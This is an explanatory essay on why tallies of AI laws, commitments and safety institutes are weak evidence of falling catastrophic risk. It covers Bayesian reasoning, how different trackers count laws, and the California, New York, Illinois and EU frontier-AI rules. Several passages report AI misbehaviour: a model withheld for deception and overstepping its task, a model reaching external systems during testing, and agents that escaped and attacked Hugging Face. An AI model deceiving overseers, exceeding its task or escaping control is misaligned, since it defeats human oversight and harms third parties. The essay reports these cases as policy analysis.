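# Counting AI laws, commitments and safety institutes as evidence of progress

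## Background: policies, outcomes and what makes one evidence of the other

A policy count is a tally of adopted laws, signed commitments or new institutions that someone offers as a sign of progress. Such counts are common in discussions of artificial intelligence. US states passed fewer than 10 AI-related laws in 2020 and 150 in 2025, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly statistical survey of the field from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. People worried about severe harm from advanced AI, such as an AI-assisted biological attack or a system that escapes its developer's control, can easily see that increase as good news.

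The rise from 10 to 150 would show that this risk is falling only if several other things were true. Many of the laws would have to concern severe harm, which not all AI laws do. Montana's Right to Compute Act, for example, protects the use of computing power against state restriction. The companies that build the most capable systems would also have to change their conduct because of the laws, or at least while legislatures were passing them. That change would have to make harm less likely, and by more than advances in the technology made it more likely over the same five years. The count doesn't measure any of these things. Stanford HAI warns that the volume of legislation is not a measure of significance, and that its data on national AI strategies show "policy intent rather than actual progress". *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026), Our World in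 Data's chart of the same report's figures for the G20 countries, carries a similar warning.

### From a law to a harm that does not happen

People who evaluate public policy distinguish between a policy's output, outcome and impact. The output is the policy itself, once a government or company has adopted it, and this is what a policy count measures. The outcome is the change in behaviour that the policy causes, and the impact is the resulting change in harm or risk.

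California's AI safety law can be followed through all three. The output is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom approved in September 2025. It applies to frontier developers, companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, which the statute sets at more than 10^26 computing operations used in training. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those companies must write, implement, comply with and publish a safety framework that explains how they will assess and manage severe risks from their models. It must cover, among other things, the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could become catastrophic, the safeguards that apply once a model reaches them, and how the company reviews both before deciding to release the model.

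Next, a developer writes the document. In May 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published a Frontier Governance Framework, which it says explains how its practices align with the California law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (OpenAI, 2026). Publication is a small change in behaviour. The larger part of the outcome comes when staff do what the document describes. They test a new model, compare the results with the thresholds, add safeguards and hold the model back if the safeguards are not good enough. Most of that work happens out of public view.

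Impact is the last step. The law prevents a catastrophe if the tests reveal a model able to guide an amateur through making a pathogen, the company withholds the model for this reason, and somebody would otherwise have used it to kill people. Every earlier step can succeed without this one. As an invented example, suppose there is a 60% chance that staff follow the framework, and a framework that staff follow catches a dangerous model half the time. Both must happen, so a dangerous model is caught only 30% of the time. The count of laws goes up by one whether or not the later steps succeed.

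A chain of this sort can begin with a voluntary commitment instead of a law. A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company or state with no legal penalty for breaking it. In October 2023, OpenAI reported its progress on promises about safety, security and trust that it had made in July, and described the risk policy it was then developing, the Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2023). A chain can also begin with a safety institute, a government-backed body that tests advanced AI systems or develops methods for testing them. An institute's findings reduce risk only if someone who can change a model or stop its release receives them and acts on them.

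### Causing risk to fall, and being a sign that it is falling

People who cite policy counts often conflate two claims, either of which can be true without the other. The first is that adopting policies reduces risk. The second is that adoption is a sign that risk is falling, whatever the cause.

A week of record aspirin sales is a sign that more people are ill, even though aspirin lowers fevers. AI laws could work the same way. In its findings, the California Legislature linked the 2025 law to advances in AI capabilities that could pose catastrophic risk. If legislators act because the danger is growing, a rising count of laws is a sign of danger rather than safety, even if every law helps keep the risk lower than it would otherwise be.

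Conversely, the law could be a fair sign of more careful conduct and still have caused rather little of it. In the same findings, the Legislature said that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" the writing and publication of safety frameworks as an industry practice. To that extent, the law codified what leading companies were already doing. The Legislature did expect some effect, since it also found that not all developers reported consistently or sufficiently. But the law's path to adoption gives some reason for caution about how much it changed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recounted in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) that the year before, Newsom had vetoed a bill meant to prevent catastrophic harm from the largest models, and then convened the expert group whose principles the new law draws on.

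A recent case shows how hard the causal claim can be to settle. In September 2026 OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because, its head of safety systems Saachi Jain said, it "didn't quite meet the bar" (NPR, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure*, 2026). The model had done badly on alignment tests, which check whether a system acts as its developers intend. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more inclined to overstep its task. The decision to hold it back is at or near the end of the chain, but it is unclear whether the California law caused it. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, called the decision "seemingly unilateral", credited the company for it, and argued that no private company should be responsible for making it. OpenAI also had its own rules to follow. According to its *Frontier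 Governance Framework*, the older Preparedness Framework remains in use alongside the new document, including where the company's practices go beyond legal requirements. Crediting the law would require reason to think that OpenAI would have released the model without it. Whether the halt is a sign of lower risk is a separate question, which depends on how often such halts happen when risk is falling and how often they happen when it is not.

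### How far an observation should move an estimate

An observation is evidence for a hypothesis if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Its strength depends on the ratio between those two likelihoods. Bayes' rule turns them into a new estimate. Write F for "risk is falling" and E for the observation:

P(F given E) = P(E given F) × P(F) / [P(E given F) × P(F) + P(E given not F) × P(not F)]

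The following example uses made-up likelihoods. An observer who thinks there is a 50% chance that risk is falling sees a busy legislative year. Such a year is 90% likely if risk is falling and 80% likely if it is not, because legislators respond to public attention and AI gets plenty of it either way. The observer's estimate rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.40), or about 53%. If the observer instead sees outside experts with access to the evidence confirm that a developer stopped an unsafe release, the estimate rises much further. Such a confirmation is 30% likely if risk is falling and 5% likely if it is not, so the new estimate is 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.025), or about 86%.

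| Observation | Likelihood if risk is falling | Likelihood if it is not | Estimate, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy legislative year | 90% | 80% | 53% |
| Quiet legislative year | 10% | 20% | 33% |
| Independently verified halt | 30% | 5% | 86% |
| No such halt | 70% | 95% | 42% |

A verified halt is less likely than a busy year of lawmaking even in the good case, but it is much stronger evidence because it would occur so rarely in the bad case. On these numbers, it would take about fifteen busy years to move the estimate as far as one verified halt, even if each year were fresh evidence. In practice the years are not independent, because the same public mood can produce AI bills in several sessions. The table also shows that a quiet year is more informative than a busy one when nearly everybody expects new laws.

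The 5% may be too low. A company can only halt an unsafe model if it has built one, so halts might become more frequent as models become more dangerous. Raising the figure to 15% lowers the estimate after a halt from 86% to 67%. Independent verification also matters, because a developer might delay a product for commercial reasons and prefer to give a safety reason. This makes an announcement by the company alone more likely in the bad case than a halt that outsiders have checked. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra was such an announcement, but the company gave up a planned release, so the decision probably deserves much more weight than another AI law.

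The same test applies to any law, pledge or institute. Would a government or company have adopted it even if risk were not falling? If the answer is "very probably", its adoption is weak evidence that risk is falling, however sincere the people behind it were.

### Two ways for a policy to come loose

There are well-studied reasons to expect organisations to often adopt policies whether or not the policies work. Sociologists use the word "decoupling" for a gap between a formal policy and practice, or between practice and its intended result.

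*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) addresses the first gap. It argues that organisations adopt the departments, programmes and written procedures that the law, the professions and public opinion regard as proper. Doing so brings them legitimacy and resources and protects them from charges of negligence, whether or not the structures work. Earlier theories held that organisations adopt these structures to coordinate their work, but a body of research had found that daily work followed the formal plan only loosely. In this account, following the plan strictly would often interfere with the work, so the two diverge, and people inside and outside the organisation avoid close inspection because it would expose the mismatch. Organisations also come to describe their goals as activities rather than results, as in "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients."

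Meyer and Rowan expected organisations in one industry to look alike on paper and to differ widely in practice. A count of published safety frameworks measures only the similarity on paper. Meyer and Rowan also denied that this gap between policy and practice is a fraud. Staff may work hard to get good results by informal means, so a company that departs from its written policy is not necessarily careless, and the policy is a poor guide to which companies are careful.

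Meyer and Rowan gave a theory with illustrations. Westphal and Zajac, in *Explaining Institutional Decoupling* (2001), applied it to data on large US corporations in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Those firms faced outside pressure to show that they kept their managers in check, and adopting a programme to buy back their own shares was one accepted way to do so. Some firms carried out the programmes they adopted and others left them largely symbolic, but a count of announcements would have treated both the same.

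The second gap, between means and ends, occurs when people follow a policy but it does not produce the intended result. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argued that this gap has become the more common and the more consequential of the two. Demands for accountability and transparency have made it harder for organisations to ignore their own policies, so they comply, but often in areas where it is unclear whether the required activity serves the goal. Bromley and Powell expected internal structures to grow more complex, reform to become endless, and monitoring to divert resources from the goal. The same problem arises in research on corporate social responsibility. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) called for researchers to study how companies' programmes affect society and the environment, as well as whether companies implement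 them.

A safety framework could fail in this second way without anyone breaking a rule. Staff might run every required test on a model that behaves better under test than in use, or run tests that miss what the model can do once somebody connects it to other software. In August 2026 OpenAI tightened its controls after an unreleased model reached external systems during internal cybersecurity testing, and paused its largest planned run of one kind of training, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). An incident like that can happen because staff departed from the rules or because they followed rules that no longer suited the model. eWeek describes the company as admitting that its safety rulebook was out of date, which fits the second explanation better. A count of frameworks would be the same in either case, because OpenAI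 had one throughout.

### Why AI risk leaves people with proxies

In many fields, researchers can judge a policy by measuring the harm it is meant to reduce. A country that passes a seat-belt law can compare road deaths before and after, because road deaths are common. The harms at issue in AI are rare or have not yet happened. California's law, for instance, defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. There have been too few such incidents to show a trend.

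The absence of catastrophe is also weak evidence that a policy works. Suppose a policy either halved the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 1% or had no effect, and an observer thinks both equally likely. Three years without a catastrophe had a 97% chance of occurring if the policy worked and a 94% chance if it did not, so the observer should now be about 51% confident that it worked. After thirty years without one, the figure would be only about 58%. This calculation also assumes that the underlying risk stays constant for three decades, which few people expect of AI.

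People therefore rely on proxies, which are measurable things that stand in for something they cannot measure directly. Proxies are unavoidable here, but some are much closer to the harm than others. Test results for a model, or a record of what a developer did before releasing it, are only a few links of the chain away from the harm. A law count is nearly the whole chain away. It is also the easiest proxy to collect, since governments publish their laws, while companies keep much of the evidence about compliance internal. Meyer and Rowan thought that organisations whose results are hard to appraise depend most on having the right structures in place, and the absence of a catastrophe is probably among the hardest results to appraise.

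## How AI laws are counted

Anyone counting AI laws has to decide which laws are about AI, which legislatures to search, and what to do when a law changes after it passes. Organisations make these choices differently. For 2024, one well-known count of AI laws in US states is almost a third higher than another.

### Two editions of the AI Index

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* counted 40 AI laws passed worldwide in 2024, up from 30 the year before. Its team searched official websites in 116 countries and territories for bills whose full text contained "artificial intelligence" in the local languages. They counted only national bills that had become law, and found 204 since 2016, in 39 countries.

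For the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI instead used a database called Digital Policy Alert and covered only the G20 group of large economies. It counted 11 AI laws for 2025. The drop of almost three quarters from the previous year's headline number is not evidence that AI lawmaking fell, because the two numbers come from different methods and different sets of countries. Stanford HAI warns about this in a footnote to the new edition.

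| Country | AI laws 2016–24 (2025 edition) | AI laws 2016–25 (2026 edition) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 27 | 25 |
| South Korea | 13 | 17 |
| France | 9 | 10 |
| Japan | 4 | 10 |
| United Kingdom | 10 | 6 |
| Russia | 20 | 5 |
| China | 4 | 1 |

The running total fell for four of these seven countries, though a total that covers an extra year should not normally fall. Russia passed seven AI laws in 2024 alone according to the older data, more than any other country, but only five in ten years according to the newer data. Portugal and Belgium had 20 and 18 laws in the older edition but are missing from the newer one because neither belongs to the G20 in its own right.

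The term "AI law" can have two meanings even within one edition. The 2026 edition's timeline lists Italy as the first EU member state to pass an AI law, in September 2025, but the same edition's chart shows ten AI laws for France, nine for Italy and five for Germany. In the timeline the term presumably refers to a general statute on AI, while in the chart it covers anything the database classes as AI-related.

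The figures for US states, which Stanford HAI still collects itself, are much more consistent between editions. The state maps in the two editions add up to 265 laws through 2024 and 416 through 2025. The difference is 151, one more than the 150 reported for 2025.

### Rival counts for the states

Two other organisations publish totals of state AI laws. MultiState, a firm that follows bills for hundreds of clients, lists 99 laws for 2024 and 145 for 2025 in its tracker, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, but 144 for 2025 in its year-end review, *2025 State of State AI Policy*. *State Technology Policy Report 2025*, by Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues (2025) at New York University's Center on Technology Policy, gives 159.

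| Tally | What qualifies | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI | Final text contains "artificial intelligence" | 131 | 150 |
| MultiState | Analysts place it under one of dozens of AI topics | 99 | 144 |
| Brennen and colleagues | AI is one of eight categories of technology law | – | 159 |

Stanford HAI and MultiState report fairly similar totals for state AI laws in 2025, but Stanford HAI's figures show 15% growth from 2024, while MultiState's show 45%.

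For 2024, the AI Index team added any law on MultiState's list that its own search had missed, so its total should include nearly all of MultiState's laws. The gap of 30 or so presumably consists of laws that mention AI but that MultiState's analysts left out, or laws that the two organisations split or date differently. MultiState already counts laws on driverless cars, facial recognition and committees that study AI policy as "AI-related", so AI may be a minor part of many of the extra laws. For 2025, Stanford HAI describes only the phrase search, so it may not have counted the two years in quite the same way.

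MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), published in November 2025, counted 136 laws and shows some of the smaller choices involved in counting. New York and several other states often use two companion bills to produce one law. MultiState merges New York's pairs in its list of enacted laws but leaves them separate in its list of introduced bills, which makes the share of bills that succeed look slightly lower than it is. The 2025 total also includes two Virginia laws that the governor signed in 2024, because Virginia's session ran across both years.

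Cumulative totals differ more. MultiState lists 271 "major actions" on AI by states, including regulations and executive orders as well as laws. Stanford HAI counts only laws, yet its total is 416. Maryland ranks second in the AI Index with 28 laws but is not in MultiState's top five, where Utah is fifth with 14 actions. So which states appear to lead on AI policy also depends on the tally.

### What a phrase search finds and misses

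A phrase search is quick and repeatable, but it finds any document that mentions AI, whatever its subject. The laws that Stanford HAI chose to describe in its 2025 edition include a Massachusetts act that provides $1.26 billion for information technology, of which $25 million is for AI and machine learning, and a New York law that requires social media companies to disclose their terms of service. A French law on access to cultural works qualified because it mentions AI as a tool the regulator can use against online piracy. France passed that law in 2021 and added the mention of AI in 2024, so the data list it as a 2024 law.

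The search also misses laws that regulate AI under another name. In 2025 New York made it unlawful to help landlords coordinate rents through shared software. MultiState counts this as an AI law and summarises it as covering "a software, data analytics service, or algorithmic device". A law worded that way can apply to an AI system without mentioning "artificial intelligence". Stanford HAI acknowledges that its filter probably captures only part of what states are doing.

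### Large laws and small ones

A tally counts each law once, whatever its scope. South Korea's framework act on AI, the basis for the country's AI governance, counts as one of 17 laws. The US National Defense Authorization Act, a yearly defence bill, can include several AI measures that began as separate bills but still counts once, so Stanford HAI thinks its figures may understate the amount of AI policymaking.

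Some of the laws counted require nothing of anyone outside government, or nothing at all. Of the 144 state laws in MultiState's count for 2025, 27 contained no mandates, and 28 placed specific mandates on private companies that develop or use AI. It is often hard to tell from a law's title whether it imposes mandates. The Curbing Harmful AI Technology Act, which one state enacted in 2026, commissions a study of chatbot regulation but imposes no rules itself, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). In a tally, this act and California's law on frontier developers each count as one law.

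A simple count treats minor and major laws as equal. Weighting laws by importance would fix this in principle, but someone would have to choose the weights, and the count would no longer seem free of judgement, which is its main appeal.

### Binding rules that no national legislature passed

China has one law in the 2026 edition's chart, the same number as Argentina and India. The same chapter reports that Chinese regulators issued final rules in March 2025 requiring labels on AI-generated content. The chart covers only enacted legislation, which probably explains why China's total is so low despite its regulators' binding AI rules.

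The country totals also omit the EU's AI Act, which bans some uses of AI and places duties on providers of general-purpose models across the bloc. The 2025 edition left out the acts of supranational bodies. The 2026 edition covers the G20, to which the EU belongs, but its chart of national totals has no bar for the EU. The totals do include Italy's law, which complements the AI Act.

For the United States, Stanford HAI counts AI-related federal regulations separately, by searching the government's official register. It found 59 in 2024 and 58 in 2025, even though federal policy reversed direction between those years. In January 2025 the Trump administration revoked the Biden administration's main order on AI safety. The regulations that the 2026 edition describes include the order that replaced it, on removing barriers to American leadership in AI, and an export control rule on advanced chips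 and models that the administration rescinded in May 2025.

These tallies all leave out some government decisions that bear directly on severe risk. For example, the Trump administration has restricted or delayed the release of some of the most advanced models on national security grounds, according to *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026).

### A law that limits regulation

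Tallies of AI laws can include laws that make AI harder to regulate. MultiState's definition of "AI-related" includes "right to compute" laws, and Stanford HAI names Montana's act of April 2025 among the most prominent state actions on AI. The act allows the state to restrict the lawful use of computing resources, including AI tools, only where this is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest".

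Subtracting the act from the count would also be wrong, because it requires anyone who uses AI to control critical infrastructure to have a risk management policy and a way for humans to override the system. A single number can't show that the act loosens one kind of control while tightening another.

### Laws that shrink after they pass

Colorado's AI Act, which became law in May 2024, was among the first state laws against algorithmic discrimination, which is unfair treatment by automated systems in decisions such as hiring, housing and medical care. In 2025 legislators tried to narrow it, could not agree on how, and postponed it to June 2026. In 2026 they cut it back, substantially by Brennen's account. In mid-July 2026 a compliance website called AI Law Tracker still listed the 2024 act as "Enacted", with a date of January 1, 2027.

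The AI Index counted seven laws in Colorado through 2024 and eleven through 2025. The 2025 edition's rules excluded repealed laws, but a law that legislators have delayed or weakened stays in the total. If the statute that delays it contains the phrase "artificial intelligence", a phrase search would add that statute as well.

Courts can have a similar effect. In October 2024 a federal judge temporarily blocked a California law on deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI) two weeks after the governor signed it. A blocked law is not in force, even though it has not been repealed.

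### The count for 2026 and federal pressure

By July 1, 2026, states had enacted 109 AI laws, according to Brennen, who directs the NYU centre. At the same point in 2025, they had enacted 121. The number of states with at least one new AI law fell from 39 to 29.

The centre publishes its full-year figure each December, and it will be higher than 109. California had not enacted any AI laws in 2026 at the time of the July count, but its legislature then passed many AI bills. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that by mid-September Governor Newsom had signed several, on chatbots and independent audits, and had yet to decide on others. In 2025 the states added 38 laws after July 1. If they add the same number in 2026, the total will be 147, somewhat below the 159 in 2025.

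Brennen thinks federal pressure may have reduced the number of states passing AI laws, which is one explanation for the slower first half. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to explore withholding broadband funds from states whose AI laws it considered onerous.

The legislative calendar may explain more of the fall of 12. Texas, North Dakota, Nevada and Montana hold no regular session in even-numbered years, as Brennen and colleagues had pointed out beforehand. Judging by the AI Index's state maps, these four states passed 31 AI laws in 2025, so their absence is more than enough to account for the fall. The comparison is rough because it mixes two tallies, but the states that did meet in 2026 may well have passed more AI laws by July than they had a year earlier.

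Brennen also checked whether pressure had affected which states enacted AI laws and found no clear pattern. About 61% of states under full Republican control had enacted one, against 69% of those under full Democratic control. States that had enacted a law averaged $742 million in broadband funding, and those that had not averaged $921 million, which might suggest that legislators held back where more funding was at stake. But moving California to the group with laws reverses the difference, changing the averages to $874 million for states with a law and $780 million for those without.

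Pressure could have changed the content of the laws more than their number. The December order said federal preemption should not extend to state laws on child safety or data centre infrastructure, and states legislated heavily on both in 2026, though Brennen thinks both topics would have drawn attention anyway. In the same months, broad protection against algorithmic discrimination almost entirely collapsed. The 10% fall in the number of laws does not reflect either change.

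Both people who want tighter control of AI companies and the companies themselves have reasons to cite a rising count of laws, the former as good news and the latter as a warning about compliance costs. In December 2026, the technology trade association CCIA described state AI regulation as expanding and used this to argue for a single national approach (CCIA, 2026).

### Counts of national strategies

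A national AI strategy usually affects what people do less directly than a law does. Stanford HAI takes its data on strategies from Oxford Insights, a consultancy that records whether a government has published a strategy but not whether it carried it out. This is the reason for the warning that the data show only intent.

More than half of the new strategies in 2024 came from emerging economies. Recent adopters include Ethiopia, Ghana, Nigeria, Sri Lanka, Nepal, Costa Rica and Jamaica. The United States and China account for about two thirds of the AI models in the same report's regional data. The number of strategies is therefore growing fastest where governments have little direct authority over frontier developers. Many of these governments also see AI mainly as a way to strengthen the state, so even a strategy they carry out in full may have little to do with severe risk.

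### What the counts do measure

The tallies are a reasonable guide to how much attention legislators give AI, when that attention began and how far it has spread. US states passed one AI law in 2016, 49 in 2023 and 131 in 2024. The number of witnesses at congressional hearings on AI rose from 18 in 2022 to 131 in 2023. Federal regulations that mention AI rose from 25 in 2023 to 59 in 2024, and mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries rose by 21% in 2024. These series come from different kinds of documents, so a fault in one search is unlikely to explain why they all rose after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. National laws are an exception, because their count in the 2025 edition was highest in 2022, a year that was mostly over when ChatGPT was released.

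A count is more informative when it covers only one kind of law. Two states, California and New York, enacted laws on companion chatbots in 2025. In 2026 fourteen states passed the same kind of law or a similar one, and Brennen reports that Republicans had full control of eight of those states and Democrats of six. This is good evidence that the idea spread quickly and across party lines, but not that chatbots became safer. Only three states, California, New York and Illinois, had enacted laws on frontier developers by October 2026, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

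## What the counted laws require

Very few of the laws in these tallies deal with frontier developers. In 2025, only two (1.3%) of the 159 state AI laws in Brennen's count did: California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Illinois became the third state with such a law on July 6, 2026, a few days after Brennen had counted 109 AI laws for the year so far, which makes one in 110. Connecticut adopted only one part of the California and New York approach, whistleblower protection for staff of frontier developers. Most of the rest concern everyday uses of AI, such as companion chatbots, deepfakes, pricing software and health insurance.

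The small share matters less than it might seem, because only a few companies train frontier models and a single law can bind all of them if they do business in the state that passed it. Lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up roughly 40% of the US AI market, according to Dougherty (2026). The content of the three laws is therefore a better guide to their likely effect than their number.

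### Three state laws on frontier developers

The New York and Illinois laws share California's main definitions, including its thresholds of 10^26 computing operations and $500 million in annual revenue, and also require large developers to publish a safety framework. California's law took effect at the start of 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, describes the final New York act, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, describes the Illinois one.

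| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025, amended March 2026 | July 2026 |
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, but framework and audit duties a year later |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

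AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the statute, sets out the California duties in full. A developer must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. A large developer's report must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. These summaries are confidential and exempt from the public records law, so outsiders cannot check whether a company has sent one.

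Much of SB 53's force depends on what each company writes in its framework. The law lists ten topics that the framework must address, but leaves the thresholds, safeguards and acceptable level of risk to the developer. A company breaks the law if it departs from its own framework, but not by following a framework that permits a dangerous release. It may also change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Holding companies to their own frameworks could encourage vague promises, because precise ones are easier to break. AEI, however, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

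The fines are small for companies of this size. California's maximum is 0.2% of the revenue at which a developer counts as large, and the penalty clause does not cover smaller frontier developers. New York originally set its maximums at $10 million and $30 million. The March 2026 amendment cut both by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) included that amendment in its April list of new and substantially updated state laws, as the only entry under frontier or general-purpose AI. A tally that treated each entry as a new law would have counted the amendment as an additional law, even though it reduced the fines.

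The Illinois audit is the biggest addition to the California model. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor each year to check whether it has complied with the act and whether its internal controls work. It must then publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report. An earlier version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, barred the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other and entitled the auditor to see unredacted documents. These audits could expose a company that ignores its framework, but they would be less useful against one that follows a weak framework.

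### The EU's duties

The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models that a company offers in the EU, wherever the company is based. Its duties on these companies have applied since August 2, 2025, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. They must all keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open-source models.

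Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes such risk above 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws. These duties go further than SB 53, which requires a company to describe its approach and then follow it. The maximum fines are also much larger, at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $300 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in any of the three states. The Act as adopted in 2024 allowed the European Commission to start imposing these fines in August 2026.

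EU lawmakers have since been revising the Act. At the end of April 2026, Orrick reported political agreement on the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package to simplify parts of it. The Commission had proposed the package mainly to postpone the rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring. The duties on general-purpose models had already begun by the time of the proposal. But the delays have encouraged doubts about enforcement. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, cite the analyst Anton Leicht's argument that enforcing the Act against frontier developers is politically fragile.

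Schwab and colleagues also describe a disagreement about how far the EU's rules reach in practice. Some hold that the rules would change little outside Europe, because a company can sell the same model everywhere and prepare the extra documentation only for Europe. Others hold that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and that building a separate model for each market would cost too much. The second view seems more plausible for severe risk, since a safeguard that a developer trains into a model goes wherever the model does. Even those who hold the first view accept that EU requirements might eventually force changes to frontier models.

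### Enforcement in California

Of the three state laws, only California's SB 53 is in force, and disputes over compliance with it have centred on OpenAI. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported an allegation by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including for loss of control over a model. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their assessments. Somebody has to compare a company's releases with its publications to find out whether it has complied, and only state officials can do this for the confidential summaries.

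California has sued OpenAI over a different matter. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the public internet in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI, for about two and a half days. The complaint alleges that the attack was foreseeable and that OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs of escape. The office served a subpoena on the company in late September (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and announced the lawsuit on November 15 (*It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

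The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes. It does not cite SB 53, although an unfair competition claim in California can rest on a breach of another law. So a major case against a frontier developer relies at least partly on general statutes that a count of AI laws would leave out.

It is doubtful that SB 53 required OpenAI to report the attack. Loss of control over a model is a critical safety incident under the law only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law sets a high threshold for casualties or damage. A model deceiving its developer counts if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. An attack by hundreds of agents could meet none of these conditions. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of SB 53 with the EU's AI Act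 that found no duty to report near misses and no way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report.

A shorter deadline would not have solved this problem either. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned of its loss of control only days later, when Hugging Face told it about the attack. California's 15 days run from discovery, and the 72 hours in New York and Illinois start only once the developer has reason to believe an incident has occurred. Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that OpenAI itself called in August for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards".

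### Studies that code legal texts

To describe hundreds of documents, researchers code them, which means scoring each one on a list of topics according to fixed rules. The AI Governance Mapping project at MIT coded more than 1,000 documents against 24 kinds of risk. The documents came from AGORA, an archive run by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. A document scored 1 if it did not mention a risk, 2 if it mentioned the risk briefly, and 3 if it set out clear measures against it, typically in a paragraph or more. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the documents. The project chose it after comparing several models with expert reviewers on six documents, which is a small test for a model that would score more than 1,000.

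*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) used the scores for 684 US federal documents from January 2020 to January 2026. Few of the documents described specific measures for the risks closest to catastrophe. Dangerous capabilities came up in 123 documents, 40 of which described specific measures. AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones came up in 38, with specific measures in 10. Risks from several AI agents interacting came up in 9, with specific measures in 1.

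Hung and colleagues then compared the documents with a survey in which 272 experts rated how vulnerable 14 sectors of the economy are to each risk. The median rating for finance was "extremely vulnerable" on 17 of the 24 risks, but only 20% of the documents that discussed fraud and scams mentioned the sector. Finance and health care had the widest gaps between vulnerability and coverage. Hung and colleagues note that both sectors are heavily regulated under general laws, which AGORA mostly leaves out, so the gaps do not mean that they lack protection. The 684 documents also include proposals that never became law, so the study measures official attention more than legal duties.

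Schwab and colleagues came closer to measuring legal duties by coding individual provisions. They studied 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, that have no frontier developer of their own but have some influence over how people use AI. For each, they recorded provisions in four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. They also recorded when they had confirmed that a jurisdiction had no such provision, which trackers of existing laws tend not to show.

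| Test | Jurisdictions that pass, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Provisions in at least three of the four areas | 16 |
| Provisions in all four areas | 11 |
| More than one provision in every area | 5 |
| A binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models | 1 (the EU) |

Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Most of these governments have limited leverage over companies based elsewhere, so their reliance on guidance and strategies may be realistic. But a tally would record activity in most of the 20 jurisdictions, even though only one legally requires developers to test their models.

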